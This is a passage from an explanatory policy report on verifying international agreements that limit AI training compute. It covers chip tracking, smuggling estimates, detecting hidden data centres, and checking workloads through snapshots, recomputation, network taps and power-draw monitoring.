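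A hundred thousand GPUs is on the order of 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. They also belong to customers who agreed to install the tool, so their replies are little evidence about smuggling. Requiring the tool would be more useful, because Nvidia would then have a reason to investigate when a reply is missing.

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and The Korea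 Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the House Democratic leader wanted to keep it there.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the measure in the final bill on 3 December 2026. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century. As Eastland describes it, the measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department might accept regular counts instead of timed replies.

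### Objections from China and the industry

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. When Nvidia released its monitoring software later that year, it said the product had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, according to Converge Digest.

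A chip doesn't need a kill switch to reply to a landmark, but the buyer has to trust that software from an American company does nothing except reply. The host of a warhead inspection has the same problem with a measuring device that the inspectors supply. China would have another reason to object if Nvidia or the US government ran all the landmarks, because whoever runs them can falsify the timings.

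An industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking would create new targets for hackers and burden honest companies while smugglers sent their replies through other networks. Nvidia's product has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Rerouting a reply makes the chip look farther away, so rerouting alone cannot make a smuggled chip appear to be in a permitted location. The concerns about security and the burden on honest companies are harder to dismiss, since a stolen key would defeat the system and honest owners would have to explain every slow reply.

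Hoefer argues more convincingly that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or a customer with ties to China. A senator's letter cited by MeriTalk refers to reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Those chips would have passed a location check. In November 2026 BIS announced a rule to restrict such remote use, and the rule depends on cloud companies knowing their customers.

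### The chips already missing

A registry would begin with a large stock of chips already in use. The Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use covers 20.2 million H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power rather than a count of physical chips. Of these, 15.7 million are attributable to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the figures come mainly from sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and do not track where the chips are. An "attributable" chip has therefore not necessarily been located. Many of the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies that Epoch AI does not list separately, so they are not all missing. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction of an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to this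 category.

Ownership is concentrated, which would help a registry. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could cover most of it by starting with these five companies, but smuggled chips are more likely to be found elsewhere.

*Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate combines two methods. In one, the researchers added up alleged cases, allowed for false or overstated claims, and assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. In the other, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably handled.

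The two methods give similar medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, but the evidence behind them is thin. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from Super Micro and Megaspeed. No court had established the amount for either company. The Super Micro indictment refers to $2.5 billion in servers and explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips did. The assumed detection rate matters even more because it could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

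Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk figure builds on the think tank's estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's method.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips, though differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of it. Nuclear inspectors likewise compare what was shipped with what was received.

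A cluster of 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, running at full speed, could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 11 hours. But the grey market that journalists describe includes many sellers with a few dozen chips each, orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one order of 2,000. Chips spread among hundreds of buyers threaten an agreement on large training runs much less than the same chips would in a few large buildings.

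## Can a hidden data centre be found?

An owner who wants to run thousands of untracked chips together needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. A building is harder to hide than a crate of chips, and its owner cannot move it. Whether outsiders can find it depends mainly on its size and on whether the owner is trying to hide it.

### What gives a data centre away

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large data centre usually has cooling equipment around the building or on its roof. Researchers at Epoch AI look for this equipment in satellite images, where it usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top. They also look for a row of diesel backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features, but the three together usually indicate a data centre.

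Construction is also visible to satellites. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but that still leaves many months in which satellites can record the cleared ground and new roofs. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show a new building, though not its cooling fans.

A large site also leaves a trail of orders and paperwork. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $3.8 billion, and its owner would have to order many chips, generators and cooling units. American owners normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings.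 Builders, engineers and guards also know about the site.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. An H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt, so the power supply and cooling plant shrink along with the number of chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else uses this much power around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
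| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large units outside | The largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Many mid-size businesses |

The most useful sign of a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is a cooling plant that is too large for its building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment that is economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Because the country has millions of commercial buildings, many of the smaller ones still have a tower, so a tower alone proves little. Analysts therefore have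 to look for a tall array of towers beside a small building.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less publicity, so they leave fewer records.

Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but analysts have to rule out every lawful site with a similar pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Analysts would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a site could forbid.

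Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

### The test behind the 10-megawatt limit

This limit rests mainly on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program designed to distinguish data centres from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

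Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were ten, a program that normally recognised only 74% of such sites would still find them all about 5% of the time. If there were thirty, a program that normally recognised 90% would find them all about as often. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognised half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time.

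The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Clymer also already knew the locations of the data centres in the sample. Unknown ones may look different, especially in countries with other building styles. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but cannot establish the smallest detectable size.

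They also do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. Anyone planning to search a whole country would need to know this.

Researchers have been trying to find data centres in satellite images for at least ten years. Buskirk (2016) trained software to do this before today's large AI sites existed (*Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*).

### Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites

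Epoch AI has tested open research on a much larger scale. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a catalogue of 13 of the largest American sites. By late November 2026, the catalogue covered 96 sites with enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment.

The search usually begins with a tip from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, after the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

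Once they have found a site, the researchers estimate its power from its cooling equipment:

computing power supply = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat.

The allowance covers heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

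Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Analysts can estimate a site's computing capacity from its power supply and the likely type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts and the equivalent of about 199,000 H100 chips for the whole site.

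On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15% of chips. The rise shows that a small research group can locate a large share of that capacity from mostly public sources.

The catalogue provides little evidence about the 10-megawatt limit, however, because its sites average 157 megawatts. Most are in the United States, where permits are often online and local newspapers report on construction. A government hiding a data centre would not announce it, so researchers would lack the tip that usually starts their search. On the other hand, the capacity missing from the catalogue is not necessarily hard to find, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest.

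Some large data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, which are the most useful sign for finding them, even though nobody is hiding these sites. Amazon's standard data centre is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as owners pack more computing power into each building.

### Two hundred innocent buildings

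Clymer tested his program on a limited sample, but a treaty inspectorate might have to search an entire country. Even a good program would then produce mostly false alarms, because hidden data centres are so rare.

Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings that could be data centres, five of which are hidden sites, and a program recognises 90% of hidden sites but wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. On average, the program would flag 4.5 hidden sites and about 200 other buildings, so only about 2% of the flagged buildings would be hidden sites.

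Suppose that analysts then check the flagged buildings against electricity records, and that this keeps 80% of the hidden sites and 5% of the innocent buildings on the list.

| Stage | Buildings under suspicion | Hidden sites among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 20,000 | 5 | 0.03% |
| After satellite images | About 204 | 4.5 | 2% |
| After electricity records | About 14 | 3.6 | 26% |

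At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, inspectors would need more than 11 years to visit 204 buildings but less than one year to visit 14. But the second check also clears, on average, almost one of the hidden sites by mistake.

The improvement depends on the two methods making different mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power data as independent, but both could wrongly flag a refrigerated warehouse, which has large cooling units and a steady demand for electricity. If electricity records ruled out only 70% of the innocent buildings, about 64 buildings would remain, and only 6% would be hidden sites.

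### Purchases, informants and visits

Purchase records can also narrow the list, because a refrigerated warehouse does not buy AI chips. Baker suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and run data centres. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. But the buyer chose to make these purchases public. An inspectorate looking for a secret project would need records from the sellers.

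People who work at a hidden site could also report it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate ways to check compliance. They regard satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them soon. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart, however, think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to work.

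They could reasonably disagree, because the chance of a report depends on how many people know about a site and how likely each is to report it. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. That falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but each has a 0.1% chance of reporting. A government that chooses loyal staff and threatens their families could make all of them less likely to report. Whistleblowers would therefore be most useful in countries where they could safely contact someone outside the project.

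A tip or a suspicious image still needs confirmation. Instruments can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from a data centre, but they have to be nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them better suited to confirming a suspicion than to searching. An inspector who can enter the building will usually see at once whether it contains racks of computers. Baker adds that chips might also be hidden in an undeclared part of a known data centre. Inspectors could compare the building with its declared design and install cameras in areas that supposedly hold no chips.

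### How small a site still matters

A site below the limit of satellite detection is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a site with 10,000 has less than 1% of its capacity. Whether such a site matters depends on the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the training-compute thresholds in several proposals. One, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach that total, which gives investigators time to find it. Another, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. A site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that in 12 days, and the site would probably not be recognisable in satellite images.

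The second proposal would also require monitoring any group of chips with the capacity of 16 H100s or more. No method that Koopmanschap and Barten examine can find a group that small from outside, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on declarations, chip records and informants.

More efficient chips also make hidden computing harder to find, because cooling equipment indicates how much power a site uses, not how much computing it does. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts of power for its computing equipment by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Koopmanschap and Barten assume.

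### Sites that someone wants to hide

All these estimates become less certain if the owner is trying to avoid detection. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also say researchers have not studied concealment enough to narrow the range much. The number of untraced chips, on the order of a million, gives only a rough upper limit.

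To keep a data centre secret, its owner may have to give up the cheapest designs and suppliers, build more slowly and pay more for each unit of computing power. Delay makes the chips less useful, because they wear out and newer ones soon outperform them. The owner also needs skilled staff who will keep the secret, and a larger project gives more people a chance to expose it. A government that considered the project vital might accept these drawbacks, but a company that could lose its lawful business would have more reason to hesitate.

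The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began a year before an agreement with the United States, it could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate, quoted in a comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that both governments act competently. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's data.

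This range is a judgement about an imagined agreement, and no one can test it against known cases. The group says its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain.

### What intelligence agencies might find

Governments can probably find more than researchers who rely on public sources, and nuclear inspectors already depend on tips from governments. An intelligence agency can intercept communications, break into computer networks and recruit people inside a project, then combine what it learns with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than the published evidence suggests.

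Outsiders can't check how well intelligence agencies do. They rarely publish their failures, and disclosing a success could expose the source. American officials were confident in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons, and they were wrong. Baker and colleagues list the same weakness for AI agreements, where a state may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but third parties will find that intelligence hard to verify. An agency might therefore convince its own government that a hidden data centre exists but still need an inspection to convince anyone else.

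*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but fill it with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. The argument is about espionage in general, but it would apply to a search for a hidden data centre that began with news reports and social media posts.

Because secret data centres may be hard to detect, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. They also warn that developers may learn to spread one large training run across many smaller sites, each of which would be harder to find.

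Chip tracking would make the search easier too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, investigators would only have to find hidden capacity that existed when the agreement began. A hidden site that could not replace worn-out chips would gradually lose computing power, but its owner could finish many training runs first.

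## Can an outsider tell what the chips are computing?

Inspectors who have found a data centre and matched its chips to a registry know how much computing the owner could do, but not what the owner is doing. The owner can use the same chips to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, without rewiring them. If an agreement limits training but allows inference, inspectors have to check what the chips are computing, and the owner will want to keep the model, the training data and the customers' messages secret.

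The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips. Most of the evidence about allocation dates from 2026 and consists of designs, simulations and laboratory tests on single chips.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional traces of their work, that owners keep a record of every training run, and that inspectors compare traces from randomly chosen chips with those records.

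During training, each chip holds part of a large model's weights in memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would pause at random moments and copy that part. The owner would keep the copy, and the inspectors would get only its hash, a short code computed from the data. No one can recover the weights from the hash, but any change to the data changes the hash, so the inspectors could later tell whether the owner had shown them the original copy.

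Inspectors can learn little from a piece of the weights alone, so the owner would also store the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Training with the same data and settings produces almost the same weights, so retraining from a genuine record should closely reproduce the saved piece. Shavit thought it plausible, but did not prove, that an owner would find it very hard to construct a false record that also reproduced the piece. Once inspectors trusted the record, they could check whether the run's size, its data and the resulting model's abilities complied with the rules.

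Inspectors would visit the selected chips or have them brought to a neutral site. They would confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They need to see the chip because someone with unlimited physical access can defeat its electronic protections, though doing so usually leaves damage.

The number of chips to inspect follows from the sampling method used for cans of plutonium. Suppose that the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and that a company with 100,000 H100s exceeds it by the same amount again within 30 days. The extra work occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with a probability q of about 3.6%, and for a 90% chance of finding some, inspectors must check

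n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q), or about 63 chips a month.

Shavit's own figures show how quickly the work grows as the limit falls.

| Limit on a training run | Chips to inspect each year, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 |

He assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. Catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would then take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. His assumption has held up fairly well, since the estimate used earlier, 20.2 million H100-equivalents, is still below his total.

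Shavit left several problems unsolved. The firmware could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. Inspectors also needed a way to test a training record without seeing its contents or repeating the whole run, which would take as much computing as the original.

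Later researchers have kept the ideas of a stored record and random checks. But they have put more effort into devices outside the chip, which owners could add to existing data centres, and into checking inference as well as training.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Recomputation means running part of a declared workload again on trusted machines to see whether the results match. The owner commits to a log of its work, for example by giving the verifier hashes of every input and output. The verifier then chooses entries at random. The owner releases the data for those entries to a secure cluster, which repeats the computation and reports whether the result matches.

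For a training run, the verifier can choose stretches between two saved versions of the model to re-run. If a company saved its model every hour for 60 days, there would be 1,440 stretches. If a tenth of them did not match the log, re-running 29 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch, while repeating only 2% of the original work.

The result may differ slightly even if the owner is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A training run repeats such operations an enormous number of times, and each step builds on the previous one, so small differences can grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*,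 a 2024 conference paper, found that training could not be repeated exactly across different types of GPU, and proposed a remedy that includes training at higher numerical precision.

Inference is easier to repeat. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a researcher who had run the same computations many times, even on different hardware, said the only true randomness came from operations that can finish in a different order each time. He also said the inference code for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, was fully deterministic. If he is right, a verifier could require an exact match when rerunning a model built this way.

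Other systems have to tolerate some mismatches. The discussion in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the normal mismatch rate in current prototypes at 1%. One participant feared that this would leave 1% of a company's output unchecked. Another replied that the rate applies to each token (a word or part of a word), so a response from the wrong model would contain far more mismatches than normal. For example, an honest 500-token response would have about five mismatches. If a different model disagreed on 30% of tokens (an invented figure), its response would have about 150. The reply is persuasive about replacing whole responses, but the verifier would still have to set a tolerance, and a looser one would reduce false alarms but miss more violations.

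The secure cluster may be a harder problem than the arithmetic. Both sides must trust it because it handles the owner's model and data, just as both sides must trust the information barrier in warhead inspections. But the cluster is a small data centre, not a box of electronics like the barrier. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Recomputation also cannot reveal work that the company left out of its log. To detect that work, the verifier needs evidence about the chips that does not come from their owner.

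### Recording everything that goes in and out

The data links between a cluster and the outside world are one independent source of evidence. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on each link that would hash everything passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work.

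The device would also standardise the timing and adjustable fields of each data packet, so that all the information leaving the site was in the part the verifier could check. Some of those fields must stay unpredictable to protect the connection from hackers, so the two sides would generate the random values together.

The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters would divide the light in a fibre, so each side could see what the other's equipment sent. The owner could recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was going to the verifier. This avoids the serious difficulty of vetting a secure chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

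The two sides still have to trust that all traffic passes through the device, so inspectors would have to monitor the building for other routes out. They would also have to guard the facility that checks the data. The owner would have to store everything the device had hashed for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that some chatbot services add about 200 bytes of packaging to every token they send. A company that sent a trillion tokens a day in this form would have to store about 200 terabytes of packaging a day, or 18 petabytes over 90 days.

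Taps at the edge of a cluster are meant to stop the owner from getting a model trained in an undeclared run out of the cluster, but they do not directly stop the run itself. Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version that taps the links between chips. A verifier could use data from these taps to check that the cluster had run only the declared work, but researchers have not yet developed a reliable way to analyze it, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

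Cankaya and colleagues have published a design rather than test results. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so the main idea could be tested soon.

A verifier could limit traffic instead of recording it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a text response needs very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips, and only a very slow link to anything outside the group. The group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The verifier would need to inspect the wiring but not the code. Such a limit would suit a text chatbot better than a service that takes in hours of video.

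### Chips that report on themselves

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. The attestation described earlier lets a chip prove its identity, and a chip with stronger security features could also prove what software it was running. When it starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs a report containing that hash. The verifier compares the hash with the hashes of approved programs. The program can run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that prevents outsiders from seeing the model or the data.

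Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this, called Confidential Computing, which customers use to protect their data from the data centre's owner. Arms control would need much stronger security, because the owner might be a government with its own laboratories and unlimited access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such an opponent. The verifier also has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. According to Baker and colleagues, checking that a finished chip matches its published design is an open problem.

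A separate security processor beside the AI chip might be easier to trust. It could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if someone opens it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

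A simpler approach uses readings that chips already produce. In Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a program collects nine of them every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. An earlier proposal used a diagnostic tool that made the work take at least 13 times as long.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari's method averaged 98.2% accuracy but fell to 42.6% against the hardest disguise tested. A more basic weakness it identifies is that software under the owner's control collects the readings, so the verifier cannot be sure they are genuine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adds that the firmware needed to authenticate such readings does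 not yet exist.

### Measuring power from outside

A verifier can use its own meter on the power supply to distinguish training from inference, because training draws power in a regular rhythm. In each step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, a cycle that repeats about once a second in a large run. They also update the model's weights, which briefly changes the current each chip draws. Inference usually has no steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

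Researchers published three tests of this idea in the autumn of 2026. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter for a whole facility (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In November, Kimpson also used a single H200, but tested whether the current matched the work that the owner had declared (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

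| Study | Data | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 real recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings over 5 minutes | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day, under the strongest disguise |
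| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of real recordings | At least 99.9% of 5-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged, for five disguises |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different data, rates of false alarm and definitions of success.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software first classified the chip's work as AI or non-AI, and then classified AI work as training or inference. They tested it on models not used in its training, which makes the 97% more convincing. For the disguised recordings, they trained it on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. Adding a check for the weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an owner who used one would need more chips or more time.

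A probe on every chip would be difficult to install and guard in a building with 100,000 chips. A meter on the main supply would be more practical, but it would record the combined power of many jobs. In a real training run, the rhythm of the power use also drifts, because chips heat up or a slow component delays the rest. In the simulation, a test for a fixed rhythm found 98% of steady runs but only 59% after a small drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar that follows a slowly changing tone. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs even with large drifts, and raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run.

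The meter would not have to be very sophisticated, but it would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms by accumulating evidence over many periods before raising an alarm. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% over the entire time monitored, and 2,000 simulated days without a large training run produced three false alarms.

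They used the same procedure against disguised runs. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, yet the verifier caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. Watching for longer helps less than the calculation for repeated inspections would suggest, because a run that is hard to detect in one period tends to stay hard to detect. If the periods had been independent, practically no runs would have escaped. Disguising a run also takes more computation. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, disguised training needed 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. Leading models are far larger, so the increase might be different for them.

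The simulation is the main weakness of the October study. Its model of training power comes from published measurements, but the researchers had to build their own model of inference and have not compared it with a real facility. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the method will produce more false alarms. Some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has a regular cycle, and so do some chips' power controls. The method is also designed for training in which all the chips work in step.

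The meter also cannot show whether a rhythm in the power draw comes from a forbidden run or a smaller one that the agreement permits. Power readings alone place only a weak limit on undeclared computation. In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from chip measurements, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity.

In Kimpson's November study, the verifier first records the chip doing the declared work and later flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying work by its power use would be difficult against a state, but might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson tested a similar arrangement, with temporary access to the owner's chip, using recordings of the chip running inference and sitting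 idle.

During a test day, he inserted 192 training episodes, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into declared inference. He left out four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but if every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had the same rate, the verifier would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large site would need a stricter rule or a way to combine readings from many chips.

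The method depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. This made the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice. In another test, the recordings used to set the alarm level included work that was missing from those used to define normal behaviour. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on the declared work. The verifier could have caught this mistake by testing the monitor on known training, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it and the working one flagged all of it. Such a test does not expose every fault, so inspectors would also need to supervise the original recording closely.

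Kimpson used one chip, a small model and disguises that nobody had adjusted to defeat this monitor. The results are strong enough to justify a trial in a real data centre, but they do not show how well the method would work against a government that understood it.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Two are to check that declared work took place as described and to check that its models, data and code have the required properties. The other two concern undeclared work, one in known data centres and the other in hidden ones. They also propose six layers of evidence, each of which could contribute to all four tasks.

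| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Most detailed view of the work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors, combined with recomputation | Can be added to existing chips | Likely to need a trusted cluster |
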